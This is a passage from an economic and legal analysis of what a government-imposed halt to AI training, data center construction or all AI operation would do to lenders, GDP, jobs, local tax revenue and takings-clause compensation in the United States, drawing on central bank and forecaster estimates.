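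Even a tenant likely to lose in court could withhold rent during the case. A hyperscaler could afford a long lawsuit, but a small developer with interest due every month might go bankrupt before it won.

### Why the damage might stay contained

Luria expects hyperscalers to save cash by building less, which would also help them repay their debts. If Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft halved their capital spending from its third-quarter rate, they would save about $420 billion a year. In two years, the savings would exceed the roughly $800 billion of debt that Barr expected the seven companies in the Fed's count to have on their balance sheets by the end of 2026. They couldn't save all of this at once, because they would still owe money under take-or-pay contracts. Oracle, which has the weakest credit rating of the five big hyperscalers, would have less financial flexibility, but the other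 four could probably pay their debts.

Lenders' losses would then fall mostly on loans to weaker companies. Investment-grade technology companies, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, issued most of the debt for advanced computing (樊 2026, *美联储重磅报告*). If they owe three-quarters of the $1.1 trillion of public debt, weaker borrowers owe about $275 billion. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees 2026), put private credit to AI companies at over $200 billion, so $300 billion is a reasonable guess for the end of the year. If a training cap led lenders to lose 40% of the combined $575 billion, their losses would be $230 billion.

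Large American banks could probably survive a loss of that size even if they bore all of it, which they wouldn't. In the Fed's 2024 stress test, 31 large banks lost almost $685 billion in a hypothetical recession, and all kept more than the minimum required capital, the cushion of shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, from May 2026, shows this cushion growing relative to the banks' assets. By November, it was close to a record high by the measure regulators use, according to 樊. Barr said he was less worried about direct losses because of this cushion and because the debt behind the boom was still limited.

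Another weakness of the banks is that they hold many fixed-rate bonds and loans, which have lost value as market rates have risen. If McCluskey is right that a pause would lower interest rates, a halt would reduce those losses while causing new ones on AI loans.

Early in 2026, several official bodies also expected limited damage from an AI downturn. Fed staff called the risks from business debt "moderate" in January, according to Fortune (2026). Aldasoro and his colleagues also described the risks to financial stability as "moderate". In April, the IMF expected only a modest effect on financial stability if the war in the Middle East slowed AI investment, according to The New Arab. But most of 2026's borrowing came after these assessments, and by October the IMF listed an AI-driven market correction as one of three growing risks to financial markets. None of these bodies was assessing the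 effects of a legal ban, which would hit every company at once and might cancel some of their contracts.

### How it could spread

The most obvious weak point is hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds that often borrow to increase their bets. Their leverage is the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, according to 樊, and a small number of funds account for much of it. Barr warned that a sharp fall in prices could force them to sell quickly, driving prices down further. In McCluskey's model, chip shares immediately lose more than half their value. A fund with $5 of such shares for every dollar of its own money would be wiped out by a 20% fall, and the banks that lent to it would be left selling the remaining shares.

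Private credit is another possible route to a crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues found that about a fifth of private credit funds lend to AI companies, but these loans make up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. If a fund lost half of that 5%, its investors could absorb the loss. Some funds have lent much more than the average, however, and investors may not know which ones. By April 2026, Blue Owl, Apollo, Blackstone and others had already limited withdrawals from private credit funds. Such limits keep the funds from having to sell loans at low prices. But a fund whose investors want to leave has little money for new loans, and many of its borrowers are medium-sized businesses unconnected to AI.

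Private lenders don't seem to charge AI companies much for the extra risk. They charged them an average of 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues contrast this with the very high share prices of AI companies, and suggest that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits. Both groups could be right about the average outcome, since a company with large but uncertain expected profits can be a fair credit risk. But lenders would share in the losses if a government banned training, without sharing in the gains if AI did extremely well. Charging AI companies almost the same rate as other borrowers suggests that lenders were paying little attention to the possibility of a ban.

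These loans last an average of 4.7 years, so many would come due within a few years of a halt. A company that could pay the interest but not the whole loan would need a new lender. If it couldn't find one, it might go bankrupt even though its data center was still earning money.

Life insurers could also lose money on data center debt, and 樊 reports that their leverage remains historically high. Insurers are less likely to be forced to sell quickly, because most of their customers hold policies for many years. A large insurer that lost money might buy fewer bonds from other companies for a while, which would make borrowing more expensive but probably wouldn't cause a panic.

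BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul sees the boom as a contest in which companies commit too much money to win a few dominant positions. He writes that "the larger the boom, the deeper the eventual bust", according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. He also thinks debt and circular financing add to the danger. If he is right, the later a halt came, the riskier it would be for lenders, but the same would be true of an ordinary end to the boom.

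### Comparison with 2000 and 2008

The American stock market lost about half its value between 2000 and 2002. Several telecommunications companies defaulted, including Global Crossing, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Bondholders lost heavily, but the banks survived and the financial system kept working.

The losses in 2008 began with subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. About $1.3 trillion of these were outstanding in 2007, roughly 9% of a year's US economic output. Large investment banks held around $30 of assets for every dollar of their own money, and they borrowed much of the rest overnight. When lenders couldn't tell which banks had the bad mortgages, they stopped renewing the overnight loans, and Lehman Brothers failed.

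The public debt for advanced computing is not much smaller in dollars than the subprime mortgages were, but it equals only about 3.5% of a year's output today. Most of the borrowers are also in much better financial shape than subprime homeowners were. Much of the debt is long-term. Beignet's bondholders can't demand their money back before the bonds are due, and most of the bonds hyperscalers issued in 2025 run for more than five years. Nervous lenders can sell such bonds at a low price, but that doesn't take cash from the company that issued them.

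The telecommunications boom is a closer match, and the Fed makes this comparison too. It found that hyperscalers' total capital spending and borrowing had not yet passed those of telecommunications companies in the cycle that began in 1995. But 樊 reports that the pace of investment may soon be faster than it was then. Until 2026, strong cash flow let hyperscalers borrow less than telecommunications companies had for a similar level of investment, but they have started to lose that advantage.

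A training cap imposed soon would therefore probably affect lenders more like the dot-com crash of 2000 than the financial crisis of 2008, with neoclouds and some developers failing and the big banks surviving. A full shutdown would be more dangerous because it would make the chips nearly worthless as collateral and might release the strongest tenants from their leases. The chipmakers, whose guarantees are supposed to protect lenders when borrowers fail, would also have lost most of their AI business.

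## What growth and employment would lose

Even if the banks came through safely, a halt would reduce spending. Companies would build fewer data centers, and households whose shares had fallen would buy less. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies workers' pay and jobs, says an AI bust could reach the wider economy through the same two effects. The effect on households could be the larger one, though most public discussion is about the data centers.

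### Why imported chips add little to American GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Statisticians usually calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = household spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

"Investment" here means new buildings, equipment, software and research, not purchases of shares. Imports are subtracted because the other terms include goods from abroad, which the country did not produce. If an American company buys servers for $100 million and $80 million goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 million, imports by $80 million, and American GDP by $20 million.

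Growth calculations subtract imports of AI equipment but add the same equipment as investment, so the two mostly cancel out. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале* (2026) overlooks this when it concludes that AI investment is holding the American economy back. It cites an estimate by the research firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter of 2026. The economy grew at a yearly rate of 4.3% that quarter.

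Growth also depends on changes in spending, not on its level. If companies spend $400 billion on data centers two years in a row, the second year adds nothing to growth, although builders are as busy as before. If they then stop, growth falls by the whole domestic part of the $400 billion. A halt could therefore make AI's contribution to growth negative for about a year, after which the economy would grow again from a lower level.

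### How much AI has added to growth

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so every estimate depends on what its authors include. In a Federal Reserve staff note from July, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, added up the contributions of software, computers, data center buildings and power facilities, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. Data that the Federal Reserve published with the note give these figures for the first quarter of 2026:

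| Component | Contribution to growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment | +0.59 |
| Software | +0.53 |
| Data center buildings | +0.03 |
| Power facilities | +0.03 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.45 |
| Total | +0.73 |

The economy grew at a yearly rate of 2.1% that quarter, so these categories accounted for about a third of growth. Their contribution varies a good deal between quarters. It was 1.01 percentage points in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.14 in the fourth, and it averaged 0.56 over the five quarters to March 2026.

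Much of this has little to do with frontier AI. Software includes payroll programs and video games, and without it the first-quarter total is 0.20 points. The import adjustment is also approximate. Households buy some imported computers, so Soto and colleagues subtract only the share they attribute to businesses. They assume this share equals capital goods' share of combined trade in capital and consumer goods. If businesses buy a larger share, the true contribution is lower.

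Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy got lower figures for 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. After subtracting technology imports, they found that technology investment added about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters, or about a fifth of growth on average. Without that subtraction, the first-quarter figure was more than 1 point. They warn that official statistics may miss some of the profit American companies make on chips produced abroad, which would make their estimate too low.

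Higher estimates usually do not subtract imports. Caldwell's (2026) analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, *Could an AI Spending Crunch Cause a Recession?*, attributes 1.1 of the 2.3 percentage points of growth in the first three quarters of 2026 to technology investment. This is a reasonable measure of how much spending depends on the boom, but not of how much American production does. Capital Economics' *AI now a key driver of growth* estimates that AI accounted for about one-third of US growth over the year to mid-2026, close to the Fed staff's figure for the first quarter.

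At the other extreme, the economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) shows that imports of computers and semiconductors canceled about all of the growth from computer and software investment in the third quarter of 2026. Unlike the Fed staff, he subtracts imported semiconductors as well as computers. He leaves out investment in data center buildings, which is too small to change the result much.

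| Estimate | Period | AI-related contribution | Subtracts imports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caldwell | First three quarters of 2026 | 1.1 of 2.3 points | Apparently not |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 of 2.1 points | Partly |
| Capital Economics | Year to mid-2026 | About one-third of growth | Not stated |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.2 to 0.6 points | Yes |
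| Chinn | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero | Yes, including semiconductors |

None of these figures fully covers the services that data centers sell once they are running. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. If data centers stay full at those prices, the services from new ones could soon add about as much to GDP as building them did. Large customers probably pay less than these advertised prices. Under a training cap, owners could keep much of the rental income by switching from training to inference.

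Moving chips from training to inference could lower measured GDP at first, even if the chips were just as useful. The national accounts treat training a model as investment in research, which counts toward GDP. When a bank rents the same chips to answer customers' questions, GDP includes the bank's services but not the computing that went into them.

### What forecasters expect when the boom ends

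Several forecasters have estimated the effects of an ordinary end to the boom. In November 2026, Neil Shearing of Capital Economics estimated that a pullback would reduce US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. His colleague Stephen Brown thought a recession unlikely if demand for AI services held up, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Brown gave three reasons. Data centers take so long to build that construction would continue for some time after companies stopped planning new ones. Much of the hardware is imported, and technology companies haven't hired many people, so there are few jobs to cut.

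Chinn's *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that lower investment and lower imports would roughly offset each other if they had similar multipliers. A multiplier is the total change in output for each dollar of spending, including what the recipients go on to spend. He later added that both multipliers may be small for equipment, but that building data centers and power stations probably does more for the domestic economy. He was more concerned about share prices. He calculated that a lasting $3 trillion fall in their value would slow household spending without making the economy shrink, but warned that a disorderly fall could do more damage by increasing uncertainty.

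A legal halt would break some of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Training cap | Construction freeze | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders finish projects under way | Partly holds | Fails | Fails |
| Demand for AI services holds up | Probably holds | Probably holds | Fails |
| Foreign suppliers lose most of the hardware orders | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Share prices fall by only about $3 trillion | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fails |

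The first assumption, that builders finish what they have started, matters most because Brown's gradual slowdown depends on it. A strict construction freeze would stop every site in the same month, so a decline that would otherwise take a year or two could happen in one quarter. A freeze that exempted half-built sites would keep most of the gradual slowdown but let more capacity come online. Under a training cap, owners would finish the sites that were still worth finishing.

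A rough calculation shows how much output would be at stake if AI construction and hardware purchases stopped:

lost output = spending that stops × (1 − share imported)

According to Federal Reserve data, American businesses were buying computers at a rate of $384 billion a year in early 2026, about $235 billion more than in 2023. Companies were also building data centers at a rate of $59 billion a year in May. If 60% of the extra computers were imported, losing this spending would cut annual output by $94 billion for computers and $59 billion for data centers, or about 0.5% of a $30 trillion economy. If all of the extra computers were imported, the loss would be 0.2%. The four biggest hyperscalers were spending about 60% more by the third quarter than in the first, which would raise the range to 0.3-0.8%. Lost spending on software, power plants and networking equipment would add to the total.

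Shearing's 0.3 points is at the bottom of that range, as expected for a pullback rather than a complete stop. The loss would be larger in later years if the boom continued. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) cites hyperscalers' plans to spend $500 billion more than in 2026.

Ana Galvao of Bloomberg gives a much gloomier estimate. She modeled a 20% fall in American share prices together with a temporary stop to data center investment, wider credit spreads and a sharp rise in uncertainty. In her scenario, world GDP falls by 1.3%, or $1.6 trillion, in the first year and US growth almost stops, according to Yicai's *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (2026). She adds that the losses could be larger if banks stopped working normally. Of these forecasts, hers is the closest to a construction freeze. It is so much worse than Shearing's mainly because it combines several shocks, most of which affect companies and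 households unconnected to data centers.

*Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Capital Economics also expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028 without any ban. If that is right, a halt in 2028 would cause only part of the fall that followed it. The macroeconomists in the survey Chinn cites named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, but their most common guess was that the recession would start in 2029 or later.

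### Taiwan and South Korea

A drop in imports would offset part of the loss to American GDP, but it would also reduce other countries' exports. A canceled order for $10 billion of servers might cost the United States $2 billion of output and its foreign suppliers $8 billion. This is why Shearing expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more than the United States.

Both countries are among those that have gained most from the boom. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, expects South Korea's economy to grow by 3.8% in 2026 because of worldwide demand for chips, according to CFi.CN's *AI投资强劲支撑 OECD上调2026全球增长预测* (2026). S&P Global (2026) found in surveys of purchasing managers that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, China, the Netherlands and the United States had beaten the global manufacturing average since late 2025.

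Taiwan and South Korea also have much smaller economies than the United States, producing roughly $1 trillion and $2 trillion a year. If each lost $50 billion of AI exports, of which $35 billion was local wages and profits, that lost income would equal 3.5% of Taiwan's GDP and 1.75% of South Korea's. The same $35 billion would be just over 0.1% of American GDP. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could sell some of the freed capacity to makers of phones and computers, but at lower prices.

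A construction freeze that covered advanced chips would hit these countries hardest. Under a training cap, they would lose orders while the surplus of chips lasted but might recover some of those orders afterward. Mexico and Vietnam are exposed too. Carpinelli and colleagues found that the two countries supplied most of the servers the United States imported in 2025, and that Mexico's exports of AI equipment had begun to rival its exports of auto parts.

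China, whose agreement a treaty would need, also depends on the boom. Capital Economics attributes more than half of China's quarterly growth in the second quarter of 2026 to AI. Britain and the euro area have much less to lose, since AI added only about 0.1-0.2% to their GDP over the previous year.

### The wealth effect

When their shares lose value, households spend less. Economists call this the wealth effect. Chinn uses an estimate of 2.7 cents of yearly spending for each dollar of share wealth, which he takes from research by Sixtine Bigot and Aurélien Espic at the Bank of France:

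cut in yearly spending = fall in share values × 0.027

| Fall in share values | Cut in yearly spending | Share of a $30 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion (roughly the fall of November 5, 2026) | $81 billion | 0.3% |
| $12.7 trillion (McCluskey's pause, after one year) | $343 billion | 1.1% |
| $20 trillion (McCluskey's pause, at once) | $540 billion | 1.8% |

American households spend about $21 trillion a year. A cut of $540 billion would be about 2.6% of that, slightly more than the 2.5% by which their spending grew in the year to September 2026, so household spending would stop growing for about a year. Most families don't change their budgets immediately after a crash, so if share prices partly recovered, the middle row might be a better guide than the last one.

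The same arithmetic helps to explain Galvao's result. A 20% fall in a market worth about $65 trillion would erase $13 trillion and cut spending by about 1.2% of GDP. The lost investment would add 0.3-0.8%, bringing the total to 1.5-2%, before any extra caution among businesses and lenders. The OECD expects the US economy to grow by 2.5% in 2026, so losing that much would leave little growth.

But economists disagree about the size of the wealth effect. Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, estimate that rising wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1% growth in US household spending in 2025. Household spending is nearly 70% of GDP, which implies that rising wealth added about 0.7 points to economic growth. The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), puts the contribution at 0.1 points. If the true effect is a seventh of Bigot and Espic's estimate,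 a $20 trillion fall would reduce spending by less than 0.3% of GDP.

The effect on American spending also depends on who owns the shares. Foreigners hold roughly a fifth of American shares. If they bore a fifth of a $20 trillion fall, American households would cut their spending by about $430 billion, or 1.4% of GDP. Some of the foreign shareholders would also buy fewer American goods.

Rich households own most of the remaining shares, and they tend to spend less of each extra dollar. A billionaire who loses half of a fortune may not spend any less. Bigot and Espic treat the wealth of the richest fifth separately for this reason. The average of 2.7 cents should already reflect who owns shares in general, so it makes sense to reduce the $540 billion further only if ownership of AI shares is more concentrated than ownership of other shares. It may well be, because founders and early employees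 hold large stakes.

In a panic, the effect could be larger than average. People who fear for their jobs save more, even if they own no shares, and banks may cut credit card limits. If a crash reduced spending by 5 cents per dollar of lost wealth instead of 2.7, a $20 trillion loss would cut spending by $1 trillion, more than 3% of GDP. Bigot and Espic warn that tighter credit and lower confidence could amplify a fall in this way. They also find that wealth has accounted for a growing share of changes in household spending since the early 1990s, so estimates from older data may be too low.

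### What would soften the blow

The build-out has been using money, workers and materials that other industries want. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, reports that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. Prices of computers and related equipment, which normally fall, rose at a yearly rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that home building shrank at a rate of 3.3% in the same quarter because data centers crowded it out.

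A halt would free some of those resources. Electricians could wire hospitals and apartment blocks, factories waiting for a grid connection could get one sooner, and computer buyers would no longer compete with AI companies for memory. The Bank of Korea's export price index for ordinary memory chips rose 21% between December 2025 and May 2026, so phone and computer makers could gain a lot.

Interest rates would probably fall too. Caldwell notes that the rate on ten-year US government debt rose 1.2 percentage points in 2026 to a peak in early October, then fell about 0.4 points as investors lowered their expectations for AI spending. He considers AI the main cause of the rise. Baker is less sure, and thinks investors may expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. Either way, the Fed could respond to a halt by cutting that rate, which would make mortgages and business loans cheaper.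 Caldwell believes this would offset an ordinary slowdown in AI spending, and that the worst case would resemble the mild recession of 2001.

According to Yicai, the OECD expected the Fed to raise interest rates in December 2026 and again in early 2027 to control inflation. If a halt came soon after, the Fed could begin by canceling further increases, and weaker demand from the halt would help bring inflation down.

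Michael Pearce, chief US economist at Oxford Economics, is more pessimistic about the next recession, whatever causes it. In *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026), he points out that a housing boom and healthy government finances supported the economy after the dot-com crash. Today there is no housing boom, and the government has less room to spend because it has large deficits and a rising interest bill. But the lack of a housing boom is less worrying than it looks, because a depressed housing industry may have more room to grow when mortgage rates fall and construction workers become available.

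These offsets would take time. Share prices can fall in a day and a construction site can close in a week, whereas lower interest rates usually need a year or more to take full effect. A builder needs land, permits and customers before hiring the electricians who have left a data center. After a severe halt, the economy might lose most of a year's growth and recover much of it over the following two or three years.

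Productivity growth from existing AI would also continue under a training cap or a construction freeze. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.2-0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth at current levels of adoption, if people come to use it more widely and intensively. Fewer than one in ten people use AI intensively at work every day, so companies could do much more with the models they already have.

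### Jobs that depend on the build-out

Official statistics don't count AI jobs separately, so the numbers below are rough. American construction companies take in about $260,000 for each person they employ. At that rate, $59 billion of data center construction supports about 230,000 jobs. Data centers contain unusually expensive cooling and electrical equipment, which leaves less of the money for wages, so the true number may be closer to 150,000. Even the higher figure is less than 3% of construction employment.

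Electricians are especially exposed because electrical systems are one of the most expensive parts of a data center. If a third of the workers on these sites are electricians, then 50,000 to 75,000 of the country's roughly 800,000 electricians depend on data centers for work.

Chipmaking employs few people for its size. American factories that make semiconductors and other electronic components have under 400,000 workers. If AI accounts for a fifth of their work, about 75,000 of those jobs depend on it. The industry's largest companies also employ few people for their size. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees worldwide in early 2025, and TSMC had about 84,000 at the end of 2024. Makers of transformers, generators and cooling equipment would also lose orders, but many have long waiting lists of other customers.

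| Group in the United States | Rough number of jobs | When they would go |
|---|---|---|
| Data center construction, including electricians | 150,000-230,000 | At once under a strict freeze; as projects finish under a training cap |
| Chip and electronics factories | About 75,000 | Over several months, as orders run out |
| AI lab staff | Tens of thousands at most | Some training researchers soon after a cap; most staff only in a full shutdown |
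| Data center operators | Part of an industry of about 500,000 | Mainly in a full shutdown |

Lab researchers are highly paid and would probably find other work quickly, though often at lower pay. Labs would still need many of them to improve products, make models cheaper to run and study safety. The last row of the table uses the Census Bureau's count of everyone who worked in data processing and hosting in 2023, including programmers and sales staff at companies unconnected to AI.

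Few people work permanently at a data center. *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 study by the state legislature's audit commission, found that a typical building had about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction but only about 50 once it was running. When Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, it planned for 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs. A training cap would leave most permanent staff in place, because the servers that run existing models would still need repairs.

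The Virginia study found that a building usually takes 12 to 18 months to construct. If projects take 15 months and start at a steady pace, a ban on new starts would end about half of the construction jobs within seven or eight months and nearly all within 15. Jobs on large campuses would last longer. Workers would have some warning, and many would have left those sites by then anyway, whereas a strict freeze would put them all out of work in the same week.

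A construction freeze might directly eliminate 250,000 to 350,000 American jobs. By comparison, employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. If nobody who lost a job to the freeze found new work, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

The wealth effect could eliminate far more jobs. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment rises by about half a percentage point for every 1% of lost output. If a $20 trillion fall in share prices reduced output by 1.8%, unemployment would rise by 0.9 points, or about 1.5 million people. Most would lose jobs in shops, restaurants, hotels and other businesses with no direct connection to AI. If INSEE's much smaller estimate of the wealth effect is more accurate, the number would be around 200,000. Uncertainty about share prices and household spending therefore changes the estimated job losses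 by much more than the total number of data center workers.

### How displaced workers fare

Losing a job can reduce a worker's pay for many years. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) studied American men who had worked for the same company for at least three years before losing their jobs in a mass layoff. Men laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings, on average, over their lifetimes. Those laid off when it was above 8% lost twice as much.

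Unlike the men in that study, construction workers on data centers are used to moving when a project ends, and many never expected to stay with one employer. But their chances of finding new work still depend on the economy. Between 2006 and early 2011, American construction employment fell from 7.7 million to 5.4 million, and in February 2010 the industry's unemployment rate reached 27%. Every kind of building had slumped at once, so a carpenter who lost a job on a housing estate could find little work on other kinds of projects.

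In late 2026, US unemployment is around 4% and many builders are short of workers. If those conditions continued after a halt, most electricians could probably find work within months, though perhaps not at data center wages. An electrician who earns $120,000 a year, spends three months out of work and then earns $90,000 a year for two years loses $90,000 in total. If 200,000 construction workers each lost that much, the total would be $18 billion. That would be serious for the workers but tiny compared with the trillions of dollars at risk in share prices. If the halt also caused a recession, the workers' losses could easily be several times larger.

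The 2001 recession shows how long that might last. Pearce notes that it was one of the mildest on record for GDP but disproportionately hard on workers, with job losses continuing into the summer of 2003. He adds that companies tend to reorganize their staff in downturns, and that their adjustment to AI has "barely begun."

### Towns that rely on data center taxes

Some local governments depend far more on data centers than the national figures suggest. The Virginia study found that data centers provided up to 31% of local government revenue in places where the industry was well established. The share was highest in Loudoun County, which is near Washington and has one of the largest concentrations of data centers in the world.

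Much of this money comes from taxes on the equipment inside the buildings. Tax assessors often value equipment by its age, so revenue can fall even if every machine keeps running. Suppose a county has $10 billion of servers, with equal amounts bought in each of the last five years. The county values them at 50% of their cost in the first year, then 40%, 30%, 20% and finally 10% for as long as they last. It taxes that value at 4%.

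| Years after the last new server | Taxable value | Yearly tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0 billion | $120 million |
| 1 | $2.2 billion | $88 million |
| 2 | $1.6 billion | $64 million |
| 3 | $1.2 billion | $48 million |
| 4 | $1.0 billion | $40 million |

A construction freeze that stopped the supply of new chips would cost this county two-thirds of its server tax revenue in four years. Old chips might hold their value better after a freeze, so the county could recover some of that money by taxing equipment at market value, if state law allowed it. Under a training cap, companies could still replace old servers, so revenue would fall less.

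Places that have only recently attracted a data center may have less to lose. Many gave the owners tax breaks that last for years, so the site brings in little money at first. These places are more vulnerable if they borrowed to build roads or water pipes for a campus that stays half built.

Grant Jacobsen and Dominic Parker (2016) found that towns in the American West that grew rapidly during the oil boom of the 1970s and early 1980s had lower incomes per person after the bust than if the boom had never happened. A halt to AI development could do similar harm to data center towns. They could avoid the worst of it if existing sites kept running, because data centers need few workers but keep paying taxes. A full shutdown would end both the jobs and the tax revenue.

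### Would a halt protect jobs from automation?

There is little sign so far that AI has caused large job losses, although some supporters of a halt argue that keeping AI from replacing workers would save more jobs than the halt would eliminate. According to Xinhua, the OECD said in December 2026 that there was no evidence that AI adoption had reduced overall employment. Capital Economics found little consistent evidence of mass displacement even in exposed occupations such as IT. It also pointed out that unemployment among recent American graduates overtook the national rate in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

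The best evidence on the other side concerns young people. Soto and colleagues cite early research suggesting that AI affects younger workers through slower hiring rather than layoffs. The unemployment rate for Americans aged 20 to 24 rose from 6.0% in January 2024 to 8.3% in February 2025, while the rate for those aged 25 to 54 rose only from 3.3% to 3.5%. AI may explain some of the larger increase among young workers, but they usually suffer first when companies hire less for any reason.

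Models much better than today's could replace far more people, and a training cap would prevent or delay that. The cap would not stop companies from automating work with the models they already have, and it might encourage them to by making computing cheaper for a while. If Pearce is right that companies reorganize during downturns, a badly managed halt that caused a recession could bring forward some of the job losses that its supporters want to prevent.

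## Who would pay, and how the losses could be reduced

If the government did nothing beyond passing the ban, private contracts and bankruptcy law would determine who bore the losses. A company has to pay its lenders before its owners, so shareholders lose first. Lenders with a claim on a bankrupt neocloud's chips get what the chips sell for. Suppliers with unpaid bills usually have no such claim and share whatever is left. US bankruptcy law puts unpaid wages ahead of most other unsecured debts, up to $17,150 per worker, but it doesn't protect their jobs. A county that borrowed to build roads for a canceled data center still has to repay the money.

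Many of the shareholders and lenders are ordinary savers. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) writes that private credit firms invest money for retirement accounts, life insurers and pension funds. He reports that in the dot-com crash, seven in ten 401(k)s, the usual American workplace retirement accounts, lost at least a fifth of their value. Taxpayers would lose money even if the government paid no compensation. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so the Treasury would lose about $21 for every $100 of taxable profit that American companies lost.

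The losses on existing equipment and buildings can be roughly gauged from the earlier estimate of $1.3 trillion in AI assets at the end of 2026. If Alphabet's spending is typical, about $800 billion of this is servers and $500 billion is buildings and their fixed equipment. The table applies the percentage losses from the hypothetical $24 billion campus to the servers. It assumes buildings lose up to 20% of their value under a training cap and 25-75% in a full shutdown. For a construction freeze, it assumes a third of the buildings' value is in unfinished sites, which lose 80%.

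| Kind of halt | Loss on existing assets worldwide | Who would pay most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | $0.1-0.4 trillion | Shareholders of hyperscalers and neoclouds, and labs with take-or-pay contracts |
| Construction freeze | Near zero to $0.3 trillion | Owners of unfinished sites and their lenders |
| Full shutdown | $0.8-1.2 trillion | Shareholders of nearly all AI companies, then lenders, and taxpayers if the government has to pay compensation |

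The table's figures are rough, and they leave out the much larger fall in share prices, the future business that chipmakers and builders would lose, and what customers would save through lower rents. The construction freeze looks cheap because existing chips might gain value when nobody can buy new ones.

### When the US government would owe compensation

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". It clearly applies when the government seizes property. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that Senator Sanders's proposal to seize 50% of the stock of major AI companies would be an obvious taking. A halt that made the same shares lose half their value would raise a different legal question, because the government would not acquire any shares.

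Since 1922, the Supreme Court has accepted that a regulation can also be a taking if it goes too far. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), it listed three things for courts to weigh:

- how much the rule costs the owner
- how far it upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner invested
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it physically seizes property or regulates everyone for the common good

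The Court has never explained how much weight each factor should get. According to the law review article *Per Se Non-Takings*, commentators often observe that the government does much better under this test than under fixed rules.

A training cap would probably not require compensation. In the campus example, the owner loses at most 40% of the chips' value. The Supreme Court has suggested that even a landowner who loses 95% might get nothing (Marien 2025, *TakeTok*). Courts also consider the property as a whole, so an owner couldn't treat the right to train models as a separate asset and claim to have lost all of it.

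Owners would have a better argument about their expectations. Ramzanali cites an order by President Trump that encouraged federal agencies to support data centers with loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives. A company that built one soon afterward could argue that the government invited the investment. But anyone who bought chips after prominent scientists and members of Congress called for a ban would find it harder to claim surprise. Marien argues that courts should also ask whether governments have long restricted property for the same purpose, a test that would favor a ban based on national security. He was writing about foreign-owned apps such as TikTok, so courts might not apply his argument to American data centers.

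In wartime cases, compensation has depended largely on whether the government took control of the property. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to move resources to copper mining, and the Supreme Court later ruled that this was not a taking requiring compensation. When the government took possession of coal mines to prevent strikes, the Court required it to pay.

The law is less clear about a full shutdown. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a man after a new law stopped him from building on his two beachfront lots. Under that ruling, the government generally has to pay the owner if it leaves land with no economically beneficial use. Few data center owners could meet that condition, because they could still sell the site for a warehouse or ordinary computing.

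Chips might become worthless, but the Court treated personal property (anything other than land and buildings) differently. It warned that owners of such property should expect that new rules could destroy its value, at least if they can profit only by selling it. That describes a chipmaker's unsold chips. A hyperscaler earns money by using its chips, so it could argue that the warning doesn't apply.

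*Lucas* also has an exception for uses that nuisance law already forbids. The Court gave the example of a nuclear plant that turns out to sit on an earthquake fault. The government could order the owner to remove the plant without paying compensation. Lawmakers can't invoke this exception just by declaring a use harmful, but new knowledge can make a previously lawful use a nuisance. A government that closed data centers after a serious AI accident would therefore have a stronger defense than one that relied on forecasts.

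A temporary shutdown might not count as a taking. In 2002, the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because the land would be usable again. But a chip that lasts six years would lose almost half its life in 32 months, so its owner could reasonably argue that a temporary ban on using chips is more like a permanent ban on using land.

### Orders to destroy chips or delete models

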